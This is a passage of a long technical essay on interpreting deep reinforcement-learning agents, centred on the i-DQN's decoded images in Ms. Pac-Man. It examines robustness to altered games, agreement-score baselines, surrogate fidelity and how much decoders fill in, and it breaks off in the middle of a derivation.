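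A newer study comes closer to the i-DQN's probable training conditions. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rebuilt more than 45 Atari games from scratch so that researchers can edit the rules. They trained PPO agents on 15 of these games for 10 million steps, without sticky actions and with up to 30 idle steps at the start. The agents scored lower in most of the altered versions, and in several games they did so even when only the drawings of the objects changed.

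Agents thus fail in altered games whether or not they trained with sticky actions. Neither study compares otherwise identical agents trained with and without sticky actions, so it is unclear how much training in a predictable game contributes to these failures. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues also caution that some modifications change a game's difficulty or its best strategy, which makes a drop in score harder to interpret.

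### Shifting the whole picture

A clean way to test whether an agent relies on absolute positions is to shift everything on the screen by the same amount, which leaves the objects' relative positions and the best action unchanged. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, did this in ten games by trimming the empty border on one side or another. A PPO agent trained on pixels lost 88% of its performance.

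The network's structure makes this failure plausible. A convolutional filter responds to Ms. Pac-Man the same way wherever she is, but the linear layer after it has a separate weight for each position in the feature maps, so what the network learns about her in one corridor may not transfer to another. The i-DQN's encoder has the same structure.

In the same study, however, the pixel agent lost only 7% across ten HackAtari alterations, which seems to contradict the collapses reported in 2025. Much of the difference may come from which alterations were chosen and how the results were averaged. Derstroff and colleagues used one alteration per game and took an interquartile mean, which drops the lowest quarter of the results, so a total failure in two of the ten games would hardly affect it.

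They also measured performance from the lowest possible score, while Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues measured it from the score of random play. In Boxing, where scores run from −100 to 100, the PPO agent in the 2025 study fell from 99 to 57 when the two boxers swapped places. That is a loss of about 42% measured from random play, which scores close to zero, but only 21% measured from −100. The 7% figure still suggests that a typical alteration may do little harm, even if some are disastrous.

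Derstroff and colleagues also trained agents on a list of the objects on the screen, with their exact positions and velocities, instead of pixels. These agents therefore had no convolutional features that could be shallow. The table shows how much performance each agent lost.

| Agent's input | Type of network | Loss when everything shifts | Loss on HackAtari alterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | convolutional | 88% | 7% |
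| Positions on the screen | simple layered network | 44% | 62% |
| Positions on the screen | transformer | 50% | 30% |
| Positions relative to the player | simple layered network | 5% | 7% |
| Positions relative to the player | transformer | about 1% | 4% |

The small losses under shifting are expected for the agents with relative positions, because subtracting the player's position from every other position cancels the shift and leaves their input the same. But those agents also coped much better with the HackAtari alterations, which change the game itself.

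This supports Annasamy and Sycara's emphasis on relations between objects, since agents that receive only absolute positions seem to learn what to do separately for each position, much as the yellow blobs suggested. But it counts against their explanation, because an agent can receive the exact position of every object and still fail in an altered game. The i-DQN's failures with the pellet and the triangle therefore do not show that its convolutional features caused them.

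## How often do the images predict the agent's actions?

If the decoded images show what makes the agent act, they should be enough to predict its actions. Annasamy and Sycara tested this with an *agreement score*, the share of steps on which the action predicted from the images matches the agent's own. Their best score was about 31%.

### From images to a predicted move

The prediction repeats the i-DQN's calculation with images instead of vectors. Its score comes from comparing the current screen with the images decoded from the keys, rather than comparing an embedding with the keys themselves.

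1. The decoder turns each of the 180 Ms. Pac-Man keys into an image, which gives 20 images per action.
2. A program computes the cosine similarity between the current screen s and each image ŝᵢ, which is s·ŝᵢ / (‖s‖ ‖ŝᵢ‖). The result is 1 if the two differ only in overall brightness, and 0 if no pixel is lit in both.
3. A softmax converts the 20 similarities for each action into weights w′ᵢ.
4. The weighted average of the fixed values gives a substitute Q-value, Q′(s, a) = Σᵢ w′ᵢvᵢ.
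5. The predicted action is the one with the highest Q′, after adding the same small exploration bonus as in training.

The agent chooses every action, so a wrong prediction doesn't affect the game. Annasamy and Sycara measured how often the predictions matched the agent's actions in five rollouts (runs of play) and averaged the results.

They did this for several kinds of decoder. A variational autoencoder (VAE) encodes each screen as a probability distribution over vectors instead of a single vector, and β sets how strongly training pulls all these distributions towards one standard distribution.

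| Ms. Pac-Man frames | Plain autoencoder | VAE, β = 0 | VAE, β = 0.01 | Deeper VAE, β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, not rescaled | 30.76% | 29.78% | 16.8% | 23.73% |
| Grey, rescaled | 19.87% | 18.14% | 10.97% | 14.56% |

The figure of 31% therefore belongs to the colour version. With the usual small grey frames, the best score was about 20%.

### Why 11% is too low a bar

Annasamy and Sycara compare these scores with 11%, the expected score for a random choice among nine actions. This comparison makes the images look better than they are, because the agent doesn't use its nine actions equally often. The three most common actions make up nearly 65% of its moves, so the most common one must account for at least a third of that. A program that always chose it would match the agent at least about 22% of the time without looking at the screen.

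The true figure could be much higher. If the three shares were 35%, 15% and 15%, the constant answer would score 35%, more than any entry in the table.

Random guessing also does better than 11% if the guesses follow the agent's own frequencies. An action with frequency p then produces a match with probability p², and the total is smallest when the three common actions are equally common and the six others are too:

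3 × (0.65/3)² + 6 × (0.35/6)² ≈ 0.16

So this kind of guessing scores at least 16%. The two best colour scores are modestly above a 22% baseline, the deeper VAE's score is barely above it, and the score of the VAE with β = 0.01 is below it. If the grey agent chose actions with similar frequencies, all four of its scores are below what you would get by always guessing the same action.

One remedy is to balance the data, as Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) did in *GANterfactual-RL* to train a network that alters game frames so that an agent chooses a different action. They made the agent take random moves 20% of the time to vary its routes, and left out the frames with those moves. They then removed duplicates, evened out the number of frames per action, and split the rest into a training set and a test set. On such a test set, always naming the same action is no better than guessing uniformly,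 so the right baseline for the i-DQN would have been 11% if it had been tested on balanced data.

In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) trained simple models to copy game-playing agents. One of their Ms. Pac-Man agents took the same action on all 173,506 recorded steps, so every model copied it perfectly. The researchers rightly treated this result as uninformative.

### Twenty nearly equal weights

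The similarity measure is also very blunt. Pixel brightness is never negative, and if the decoder's outputs aren't negative either, every cosine lies between 0 and 1. The largest possible weight goes to an image identical to the screen when the other 19 share no lit pixel with it:

e¹ / (e¹ + 19e⁰) = 2.718 / 21.718 ≈ 12.5%

Equal weights would be 5% each. The network's own dot products have no such limit, and training concentrates its attention on very few keys. If the 20 values are evenly spaced between −25 and 25, a substitute Q-value cannot exceed about 6.4, while the network's own Q-values can approach 25.

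The narrow range is probably harmful, because the shared background makes the actions unlikely to stay in the right order. Suppose 1,000 pixels of a screen are lit equally, and 20 of them belong to Ms. Pac-Man. An image that shows her in the right place has a cosine of 1 with the screen. An image with the same maze but her in the wrong place still has a cosine of 0.98. If only one of an action's 20 images has her in the right place, the softmax gives that image 5.1% of the weight and each of the others 5.0%.

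If the matching image is the one for a return of 25, the substitute Q-value for that action is about 0.025, and an action with no matching image gets 0. If the first action's image for −25 also showed Ms. Pac-Man in the right place, the two images would cancel and the advantage would disappear. When the weights are this close to equal, all the images affect the prediction, and those for the most extreme returns affect it most. About half of the 20 images stand for negative returns, which never occur in Ms. Pac-Man, so the prediction depends about as much on images for impossible returns as on the ones with the yellow blobs.

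The maze may also push the prediction towards the same action on every frame, because its contribution to each cosine hardly changes during play. An action whose high-return images reproduce the maze well has an advantage on every frame that Ms. Pac-Man's position can seldom overcome. The agent's most common actions may well have this advantage, since their images are the clearest. This could account for part of the 31%. A breakdown by action would show whether it does, but Annasamy and Sycara give only totals.

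Both problems have simple remedies. Subtracting the average screen before the comparison would remove most of the maze. Multiplying the cosines by 100 before the softmax would turn a lead of 0.02 into 2, raising the matching image's weight in the example from 5.1% to 28%. The paper reports neither variation.

### Reading a low score, and a high one

Annasamy and Sycara would have taken a result of 80–90% as a sign of memorisation, but theirs was far lower. They suggested that the decoder, which never trained on the keys, may draw them badly. The images could also be good but the cosine comparison could fail to use them, or the memorisation hypothesis could be false. This one result isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

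Comparing the decoders gives weak evidence that the objects in the better images carry some information about the agent's moves. The VAE with β = 0.01 produced images with almost no objects, and its colour score was 14 percentage points below the plain autoencoder's. But each type of decoder was probably trained together with its own agent, and differences in the agents' habits may have affected the scores. The deeper VAE scored 7 points below the plain autoencoder, even though its ghosts and Pac-Men seemed slightly clearer.

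Running the calculation in stages would separate the explanations better. The first stage could leave out the images and compare embeddings with keys by cosine similarity instead of dot product. If agreement with the agent collapsed at this stage, the similarity measure would be the cause. The second stage could replace each decoded image with a real screen that attends strongly to the same key. If that raised the score substantially, the problem would be in the decoder.

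A score of 80–90% would also have been ambiguous. In *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain*, Sieusahai and Guzdial (2021) trained a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, to copy Rainbow, an improved deep Q-network. The tree received the positions and velocities of the shapes on the screen. In Ms. Pac-Man it predicted the agent's action 98% of the time, or 89% with sticky actions. These scores are above or near the top of the range that was supposed to indicate memorisation, but they don't show that Rainbow memorised anything, because a list of remembered positions and a general rule about pellets can produce the same moves on a route that the agent repeats in every game.

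Sieusahai and Guzdial knew that their model might predict the right action for the wrong reason. They used a larger set of trees to find the shapes that mattered most to its predictions, altered those shapes to change the prediction as much as possible, and checked whether the agent's action changed too. The action changed in 95% of the Ms. Pac-Man cases and in 72% on average across 13 games, with a low of 41% in Asterix. This is better evidence than agreement alone. But they don't report how often equally large changes to other shapes changed the action, so we can't tell how much of the 95% is due to having picked the right shapes.

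### Giving the image back to the agent

A re-encoding check feeds the reconstruction ŝ to the agent as if it were a real screen and compares Q(ŝ, a) with Q(s, a) for every action a, where s is the original screen. This requires no measure of similarity between the two images, and differences between them count only to the extent that they change the agent's Q-values.

Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built this comparison into the training of a VAE. They collected 10,000 frames from a trained agent's play and added the following term to the loss:

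‖A(s) − A(ŝ)‖²

A stands for the agent's outputs, which for a Q-network are its Q-values. They also gave more weight to errors in pixels that the agent's output was sensitive to. They then let the agent play while it saw only reconstructions. The table gives average scores over 20 runs. The scores for Atlantis and Q*bert are clearly not in the games' usual points.

| What the agent saw | Pong | Atlantis | Q*bert |
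|---|---|---|---|
| Original frames | 14 | 108 | 64 |
| Reconstructions, plain VAE | −8 | 95 | 26 |
| Reconstructions, weighted pixel errors only | 4 | 98 | 28 |
| Reconstructions, full loss | 14 | 109 | 31 |

The agent won Pong comfortably on the original frames but clearly lost when it played from the plain VAE's reconstructions. Rupprecht and colleagues point out that such models tend to blur small details like the ball, which barely raises the pixel error but greatly affects play. Training with the full loss function fixed this completely in Pong but left the agent with less than half of its original score in Q*bert, so success in one game doesn't guarantee success in another.

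Their VAE encodes the screen rather than the agent's embedding, so these results concern how good an image has to be, not what an embedding contains. The same check would also work for the i-DQN's keys. If the label "right, 25" is correct for an image, the network should give moving right a value near 25 when it receives that image, with most of the attention on the same key. Annasamy and Sycara report no such test, though it would have been quick to run and would have shown whether the problem lay in the decoder.

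Comparing Q-values also avoids a problem with counting matched actions. If two actions have Q-values of 20.0 and 20.1, a tiny error can reverse their order. That counts as a complete mismatch, even though the predicted returns are almost the same. Such near-ties are probably common for the i-DQN in Ms. Pac-Man, where many Q-values are likely close to the ceiling of 25, so the 31% agreement may understate how well the images do.

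When the decoder's training includes the agent's outputs, as in the full loss above, the decoder may learn to add faint patterns that produce the right Q-values but mean nothing to a person. An image can then pass the check without being a good explanation.

### Letting the pellets vote

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning*, adopted the agreement score and defined it for any method of predicting an agent's action. Their own method doesn't use a decoder. In Ms. Pac-Man, their most successful version blanks out one pellet at a time and records how far the agent's preference for each action falls. Each pellet counts as one vote for the action whose preference fell most. The method predicts the action with the most votes from pellets within a certain distance of Ms. Pac-Man. A variant counts all the pellets but gives the near ones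 much more weight.

| Game | Votes within a distance | Votes weighted by distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, i-DQN | 39% | 30% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, another agent | 37% | 31% |
| Space Invaders | 34% | 31% |
| Breakout | 46% | 33% |
| Simplified Pac-Man | 66% | 68% |

It is safest to assume that voting and the i-DQN's own decoded images predict the i-DQN's actions about equally badly. Chen and colleagues conclude that voting does better, by 39% to 31%, but they took the 31% from the earlier paper, so the two figures come from different games. They also chose the best distance and the best of five ways to measure a pellet's influence, apparently on the same frames that they scored. Their appendix is supposed to give the full results behind the 39%, but it lists nothing above 33% for the i-DQN.

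The much higher scores in simplified Pac-Man are not comparable with the rest, because the agent receives grids that show exactly where everything is. It also has only four actions, so guessing uniformly at random scores 25%.

Agreement is more useful for comparing agents under the same measure, because some of its flaws then affect all of them alike. Chen and colleagues compared four agents that won 0%, 8%, 49% and 90% of their games of simplified Pac-Man. Votes from ghosts predicted the moves of the agent that never won almost as well as they predicted those of the better agents, but votes from food did not. They inferred that an agent learns to avoid ghosts before it learns to eat. The inference is reasonable, although the agents may also have differed in how often they used each action.

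### Matching the moves and matching the score

A *surrogate* is a simple model trained to copy an agent, and its *fidelity* is its agreement with the agent. The recent studies also let the surrogate play by itself and record its return, which often diverges from its fidelity.

Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, found that a surrogate for a Ms. Pac-Man agent matched the agent on 82.9% of steps but played badly. In RoadRunner, a decision tree matched the agent on 54.7% of steps but scored slightly more than it did. In *ReShap*, Qian and colleagues compared two surrogates for an agent that lands a spacecraft. A decision tree had 78.0% fidelity and earned 45.6% of the agent's return. A logistic regression, which scores each action by adding up weighted features, had 73.0% fidelity and earned 198.4% of the agent's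 return.

Part of the reason is that fidelity is usually measured on situations that the agent itself reached. A surrogate that plays alone has to live with its mistakes, and one wrong turn can lead to screens on which nobody has compared the two. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a bound on the damage. Suppose two policies always choose a definite action, and they disagree on a share ε of the steps when one of them plays. Over H steps, their average scores can differ by at most

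B × min(1, Hε)

where B is the range of possible scores. With 98% agreement, ε is 0.02 and Hε reaches 1 after 50 steps, which is about three seconds of Ms. Pac-Man. From then on the bound excludes nothing. It describes the worst case, though, and many wrong moves are harmless: the *ReShap* decision trees earned almost exactly the same return in Ms. Pac-Man as two of the agents they copied.

The amount of agreement needed depends on the purpose. *DreamTest* (2026) uses a learned model to predict how an agent's episodes would unfold, to find starting conditions under which the agent is likely to fail. It separately measures how well the model reproduces the agent's actions, the course of the episode and when it ends. The model explained 64% of the variation in the agent's actions for a car that drives from camera images, compared with 82% in a parking task. But the predicted episode lengths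 followed the real ones more closely for the camera-driven car, with a rank correlation of 0.82 compared with 0.74 for parking. This was good enough because the model only had to rank risky conditions above safer ones.

Qian and colleagues treat return as the main measure and fidelity as secondary, which makes sense for a surrogate that will replace the agent. For an explanation, fidelity should come first, since a surrogate that earns twice the agent's return is evidently doing something the agent does not do. The i-DQN's images were meant as an explanation, so Annasamy and Sycara were right to count matching actions, even if their way of predicting those actions was too crude to test the images fairly.

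## How much of an image comes from the decoder and not from the agent?

The i-DQN's image for "right, 25" shows yellow blobs in a maze. The agent may have learned to encode the blobs because this helped it score points. But the reconstruction loss also trains the encoder and may have kept the blobs in the embedding even if the agent didn't use them. Even untrained convolutional layers pass on much of a picture because of how they are built. The decoder may also add what usually appears in the thousands of screens it was trained on.

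All four sources can contribute to the same pixels, so their contributions can't be told apart by looking at the finished image. Separating them requires changing one source at a time and measuring the effect on the images or the features.

### Clearer images, lower scores

Annasamy and Sycara varied only the weight of the reconstruction loss in Ms. Pac-Man. They also ran a version with ten times the usual weight on the Bellman and distributional losses, which makes reconstruction relatively less important. Each score is an average over three runs.

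| Bellman and distributional weights | Reconstruction weight | Score | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 6,132 | the standard ones |
| 1 | 0.5 | 3,245 | better |
| 1 | 5.0 | 3,013 | better |
| 10 | 0.05 | 5,267 | poor, sometimes with no objects |

The agents with the best images scored about half as much as the standard agent. The difference between 3,245 and 3,013 could easily be chance with so few runs, but the drop from 6,132 is large. A clear image is therefore poor evidence that an agent has learned the game well. The last row also supports this, since that agent scored more than twice as much as Double DQN even though its images sometimes left out the objects.

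A heavier reconstruction loss could improve the images by making the encoder keep more detail or by making the decoder learn faster. The first is more likely if the i-DQN used an optimiser such as Adam or RMSprop, as most Q-networks do, because these divide each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. The decoder's weights get gradients only from the reconstruction loss, so multiplying that loss by ten leaves their steps almost unchanged. The encoder gets gradients from all four losses, so a heavier reconstruction loss has more influence on how it changes.

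So even at the standard weight, the embedding probably contains some detail that only the decoder uses. Annasamy and Sycara don't report how much, because the reconstruction loss also trained the encoder in all their runs. If they had blocked that loss's gradients at the embedding, they would have had an ordinary reward-trained encoder with a decoder attached, and the decoder's images would have made a useful comparison.

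### Features trained by reward alone

Other researchers have trained decoders on features learned without a reconstruction loss. In *Loss is its own Reward*, Shelhamer, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2016) used agents trained with A3C, a method that learns action probabilities together with an estimate of future reward. They froze each agent's encoder, which had the same design as the 2013 deep Q-network's, and trained new output networks on the layer from which the agent computes its actions.

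One of these networks was a VAE that reconstructed the screen. The others predicted the sign of the immediate reward, picked out a frame that did not belong in a short sequence, or inferred which actions the agent had taken between frames. The table compares each result with that of a network whose encoder was trained for the task from the start, so 100% means the frozen features did just as well.

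| Task | Pong | Q*bert | Seaquest | Space Invaders | BeamRider | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the screen | diverged | 71% | diverged | 72% | 65% | diverged |
| Predict the reward | 99% | 63% | 67% | 29% | 25% | 44% |
| Find the misplaced frame | 91% | 33% | 43% | 38% | 42% | 117% |
| Infer the actions | 56% | 62% | 58% | 69% | 62% | 81% |

"Diverged" means training broke down. In the other three games, the frozen features gave clearly worse reconstructions than an encoder trained for reconstruction. Shelhamer and colleagues inferred that reward-trained features are narrowly tuned to the game's reward. Reconstructions were even worse with frames from random play, so the features also seem tuned to the situations the trained agent meets.

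The three breakdowns are harder to interpret. Pong is the simplest of these games, and its features worked almost perfectly for predicting rewards and well for finding the misplaced frame. Its reconstruction probably failed because of a problem in training the VAE, not because the features contained so little. Features can also do poorly on a test and still be useful to the agent. The Space Invaders agent reached 1,102 points with features that did badly at predicting the immediate reward. A shot takes time to reach its target, so the features can contain information that points are coming without containing the step on which they will arrive.

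In *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images*, Yarats, Zhang and colleagues (2019) compared encoders trained with and without a reconstruction loss. Their agents controlled simulated bodies instead of playing Atari games. On a task where a two-legged "cheetah" has to run, they trained both agents until performance stopped improving, then froze the encoders. They fitted a linear map from each encoder's 50-number embedding to the true state of the body (8 positions and 9 velocities). The map tracked the true values well for the encoder trained with reconstruction, and much less well for the other.

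This fits the idea that a scene is recoverable because of the reconstruction loss. But the two agents also differed greatly in skill. The agent without reconstruction scored 366 on this task, while an agent that received the true body state scored 836. Adding the reconstruction loss brought the pixel agent up to the level of the best methods of the time. Some of the information may therefore be missing because the agent without reconstruction had not learned to run properly, and a better agent trained only on reward might have encoded more.

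The reconstruction loss raised scores here but lowered them in the i-DQN. Recent results are also mixed. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) trains robot controllers inside a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next. Removing the image reconstruction loss from the world model made the controllers improve less. The paper also cites a 2026 study of another world model, LeWorldModel, in which removing the decoder improved planning, and suggests that planning benefits from more compact features. Training with a decoder changes the agent either way, so images from an agent trained with one may reveal little about an agent trained without one.

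### What an untrained encoder preserves

A decoder can recover a good deal from an encoder that has learned nothing. Suppose a decoder restores 70% of the variation in a set of screens from a trained encoder's features, but 75% from the features of the same encoder with random weights. The images from the trained encoder are then no evidence that training caused the encoder to keep the details they show.

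*Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) reports this control for nine convolutional networks trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. These networks are not agents, but they are built from the same kind of layer.

Spiridonov and colleagues tested one layer at a time. They cut a small patch from the layer's input, computed the layer's output for that patch, and fitted a linear decoder to estimate the patch from the output. They used patches from 40,000 images to fit the decoder and patches from 8,000 other images to score it:

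R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the patches)

A perfect decoder scores 1, and one that always answers with the average patch scores 0. Spiridonov and colleagues call this score *recoverability*. They then gave the layer random weights, kept the patches the same and fitted a new decoder. The difference between the two scores measures what training added:

R²(trained) − R²(random)

Averaged over each network's layers, the difference was negative in eight of the nine networks and ranged from −0.103 in AlexNet to +0.006 in ResNet18. Spiridonov and colleagues treat differences smaller than about 0.01 in either direction as too small to trust, since changing the decoder can shift the result by that much. By that standard, the difference was clearly negative in AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, and clearly positive in none of the networks.

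Training mostly left recoverability unchanged or reduced it. To find out why, Spiridonov and colleagues copied single properties of the trained weights into random layers. Copying the directions in which the trained weights respond to the input usually raised recoverability, which suggests that training aligns the filters with real variation in the images. Copying how rarely each filter becomes active lowered recoverability in every network, including four others trained on smaller photographs. If a filter outputs zero for most patches, a decoder can't use its output to distinguish those patches. In ResNet50 these effects nearly cancelled out.

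The control also helps show whether a difference between two networks comes from a layer's weights or from its inputs. Spiridonov and colleagues trained VGG16 once to sort small photographs into 10 classes and once to sort them into 100. In the last layer, recoverability was 0.98 for the first network and 0.75 for the second. The average difference between the two networks was 0.124 with trained weights and 0.123 with random weights. The difference therefore came from the inputs that reached each layer, not from how its own weights treated them, so it is not evidence that training on the harder task made the layers discard more.

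The study is a limited guide to reconstructed screens. It measures how well each layer preserves its own input, but an i-DQN image depends on every step from screen to embedding, and small losses can add up. Wider decoders also recovered more from layers that compress their input heavily, so the scores are lower bounds. The sign of the difference was more stable than the scores, staying the same in 18 of 20 cases when the researchers replaced the linear decoder with the widest one.

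The best predictor of how well an image could be recovered from a layer was how much the layer had to compress its input. Spiridonov and colleagues count the independent directions that account for 98% of the variance in a layer's input patches, and divide by the number of filters. When this ratio was below 1, the layer preserved almost everything, however deep it was in the network. The i-DQN's first layer has 32 filters for patches of 4 × 8 × 8 = 256 numbers, a nominal eightfold compression. The real compression is probably far milder, because much of a game screen never changes and constant pixels add no directions to the count. If so, even random filters would preserve most of what varies on the screen.

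### The same control on Atari agents

A version of this control exists for game-playing agents, but it uses probes instead of image decoders. A *probe* is a small model trained to predict one chosen quantity, such as the ball's height, from frozen features. Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, found where 22 games store such quantities in the console's memory, so they could check the probes' predictions. They mainly studied other ways of training encoders, but in an appendix they also tested encoders from PPO agents trained for 50 million frames.

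The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of a probe's answers that are correct with the share of cases it finds. A perfect score is 1. The "constant guess" is always the most common value, and the last column gives scores for an encoder of the same design trained directly to predict these quantities.

| Game | Agent's average reward | Constant guess | Untrained encoder | Agent's encoder | Encoder trained on the answers |
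|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 4,588 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| Space Invaders | 2,893 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.65 |
| Breakout | 580 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.87 |
| Pong | 21 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.88 |
| Tennis | −4 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Mean of 22 games | | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.78 |

The agents' encoders did worse than untrained ones in 20 of the 22 games, the same in Asteroids and better only in Tennis. Games in which the agent learned nothing, such as Montezuma's Revenge, where it never scored, are not the only reason for the gap. Without the five games in which the average reward was zero or negative, the means are still 0.35 for the untrained encoder and 0.26 for the agent's.

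These results do not mean that the agents' features contain less information about the game than a random network's. The Pong agent won every point, so its features must contain some information about the ball. A probe has to pick the exact value of each quantity from 256 possibilities, while the agent only has to choose whether to move its paddle up or down. Training may well have replaced the exact positions with information more useful for that choice. Anand and colleagues call these results preliminary.

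Training an encoder to reconstruct the screen did not help with these probes either. A VAE in the same study had a mean of 0.38, the same as the untrained encoder. So a linear model cannot necessarily recover the information that a reconstruction loss preserves.

Untrained features can even be enough to play well. The five Pong agents that Norton trained on random convolutional layers finished with scores between +16 and +20, out of a possible 21, although they needed at least 8.9 times as many steps to break even as an agent with a trained encoder. A decoder attached to those layers could probably draw the ball and the paddles, but that would not show that the encoder had learned to represent them. Training the encoder makes more of a difference in Breakout, where *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* found that, over 50 million steps, agents with random encoders averaged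 at least 200 points less than an agent with a trained one.

None of these studies trained the same image decoder twice, once on an agent's embeddings and once on those of an untrained copy of the agent. Until someone does this for the i-DQN, it is unclear how much of its images comes from what the encoder learned.

### What the decoder fills in

The decoder's most obvious contribution is the background. If a pixel has the same value in every training frame, the decoder minimizes the squared error by always outputting that value, whatever the embedding. It can store such pixels in its own weights, so an i-DQN image that shows the maze walls correctly is not evidence that the embedding encodes them.

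A decoder can achieve a low pixel error largely by reproducing the background. Shelhamer and colleagues list the error of a VAE trained from scratch on random play and, apparently, that of a fixed image showing the most common pixel values. In Pong, the fixed image's error was 2.48, only about one and a half times the VAE's 1.6. In BeamRider, where more of the screen changes, the fixed image's error was 59.7 and the VAE's was 2.5. R² is a fairer measure for games because reproducing the parts that never change doesn't raise it.

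The decoder also has to fill in whatever the encoder has discarded. If two screens a distance D apart have the same embedding, the decoder produces the same image for both, and that image must be at least D/2 away from one of them. A larger or better-trained decoder can't remove this error. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) derives limits of this general kind that apply to any decoder. The limits become worse as noise increases, because more images then fit the same measurement. In its experiments, a decoder trained with a lot of noise added more false details, and worse ones, than a decoder trained with less.

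Images decoded from the i-DQN's keys are also harder to interpret, because the decoder never trained on those keys. This may be why the images are clearest for the agent's most common actions, whose keys probably lie closer to the embeddings in the training data. A clear image may therefore reflect how often the agent took an action rather than how well it learned when to take it.

Annasamy and Sycara reconstructed the key for one action and return in four ways to see how much the choice of decoder matters. The variational autoencoder with β = 0 produced a sharper image than the plain autoencoder, and the ghosts and Pac-Man were slightly clearer with a deeper version. With β = 0.01, almost all the objects disappeared.

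A higher β makes the codes for different screens more alike. In the extreme case, the codes no longer distinguish the screens, so the decoder draws their average. If Ms. Pac-Man covers a given pixel in 1% of frames, the average there is 99% background, so she is almost invisible.

The four images don't completely isolate the decoder's effect. As with the agreement scores, each variant probably had its own encoder and keys, so the "same" key has the same action and return in each variant, but not the same vector. Training several decoders on one frozen agent would isolate the effect better, because any difference between their images would come from the decoders. Details that appear in all the images could still come from the decoders' shared training frames rather than from the agent.

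Allakhverdov and colleagues trace the failures of learned inverses to the same two causes, discarded information and unfamiliar features, and say that how well a decoder handles unfamiliar features is an open question. They propose that anyone who edits features and decodes the result should use a decoder whose usual distortions are smaller than what is being studied, and which was trained without any information about the edit.

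The first precaution worked for their experiments, which changed the colours of a whole photograph. It is much harder to follow in Ms. Pac-Man, where the evidence is blobs about as small as the distortions one might expect. The second guards against a decoder that has learned to give the expected answer, but it doesn't help with an unfamiliar key.

Newer decoders produce more convincing images, which makes the problem harder to notice. *FeatInv* (2025) turns the features of image classifiers into pictures with a diffusion model, a network that builds images from random noise, already trained on a large collection of photographs. *Conditioning Source and Velocity* (2026) also starts from a random draw and uses the features to guide it towards an image. Both methods were made for photographs rather than games.

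A decoder trained on squared error produces a blur where the features leave a detail uncertain, but these methods can produce one sharp possibility. A sharp ghost in such an image might be in the features, or the decoder might have filled in a typical ghost. Repeating the random draw helps to distinguish these cases, because the features don't fix a detail that changes from one draw to the next. Repetition doesn't solve the problem of unfamiliar vectors, since a decoder can produce the same error every time. *FeatInv* recommends developing a way to detect features outside the range that its decoder can handle. Annasamy and Sycara hoped that generative adversarial networks, an earlier method for making realistic images, would handle unfamiliar embeddings better, but a more realistic image of a key isn't necessarily more accurate.

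### Images of the wrong network

In the cases so far, the decoder at least received features from the network under study. But *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Pandev, 2025) drew conclusions about agents from images that did not involve the agents' networks.

Pandev trained five agents for a million steps each on CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels. One was a deep Q-network, and three others received extra reward for exploring. Pandev then trained a separate VAE on the frames each agent had collected. Each VAE had its own encoder, which compressed each frame to 32 numbers, and its own decoder.

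The agents affected the VAE's reconstructions only by choosing which frames to collect for its training. The reconstructions were sharp for two of the exploring agents and blurry for the deep Q-network, but they would have been just as blurry if a person had played through exactly the same frames as the deep Q-network. Pandev nevertheless took the sharp images as a sign of "strong internal state representations" and the blurry ones as a sign of underdeveloped or noisy encodings.

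The images may still partly reflect which states each agent visited. Pandev's description of the method is more accurate on this point, because it presents the VAE partly as a way to study the distribution of those states. The same interpretation applies to the study's scores for how neatly the codes form clusters (0.46 for the best agent and 0.28 for the deep Q-network), because the codes also come from the VAEs.

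A fair comparison would run the same frames through all five agents and train an identical decoder on each agent's embeddings. An untrained network should go through the same procedure, because its images might be as sharp as any agent's.

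## Can an agent use something that its reconstruction leaves out?

A decoder can omit things as well as add them. Small objects are the most likely to be left out, and in many Atari games scoring depends on a small object such as a ball or a bullet. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. One agent scored about 359 points per game, although the images decoded from its features showed no ball.

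### What a missing ball costs

Take a grey frame of 84 by 84 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1, and a ball of 2 by 2 pixels that is 0.5 brighter than the background. A decoder that draws everything perfectly except the ball has a squared error of

4 × 0.5² = 1

A decoder that draws the ball but makes each of the 7,056 pixels too bright by e has a squared error of 7,056e². When e is 1/84, or about 1.2%, the reconstruction loss penalises this as heavily as leaving out the ball, though hardly anyone would notice the change in brightness. Training therefore improves the large areas first, and the ball adds so little to the gradient that the decoder may never learn to draw it.

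*Action-Conditional Video Prediction using Deep Networks in Atari Games* (Oh et al., 2015) describes this problem in networks trained to predict the next frames of a game. The networks predicted bullets in Space Invaders badly, which Oh and colleagues attributed to the small squared error that bullets produce. Another network never received the player's actions, so it could not predict where the player's character would go. Yet in every game but Seaquest, its pixel error was not much larger than that of the networks that received the actions.

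A ball can also fade from an image because the embedding leaves its position open. The result that Dosovitskiy and Brox relied on, that the best decoder under squared error averages all the images sharing an embedding, can be derived one pixel at a time. Suppose the pixel's value x varies among those images, and the decoder outputs c for all of them. The expected squared error is
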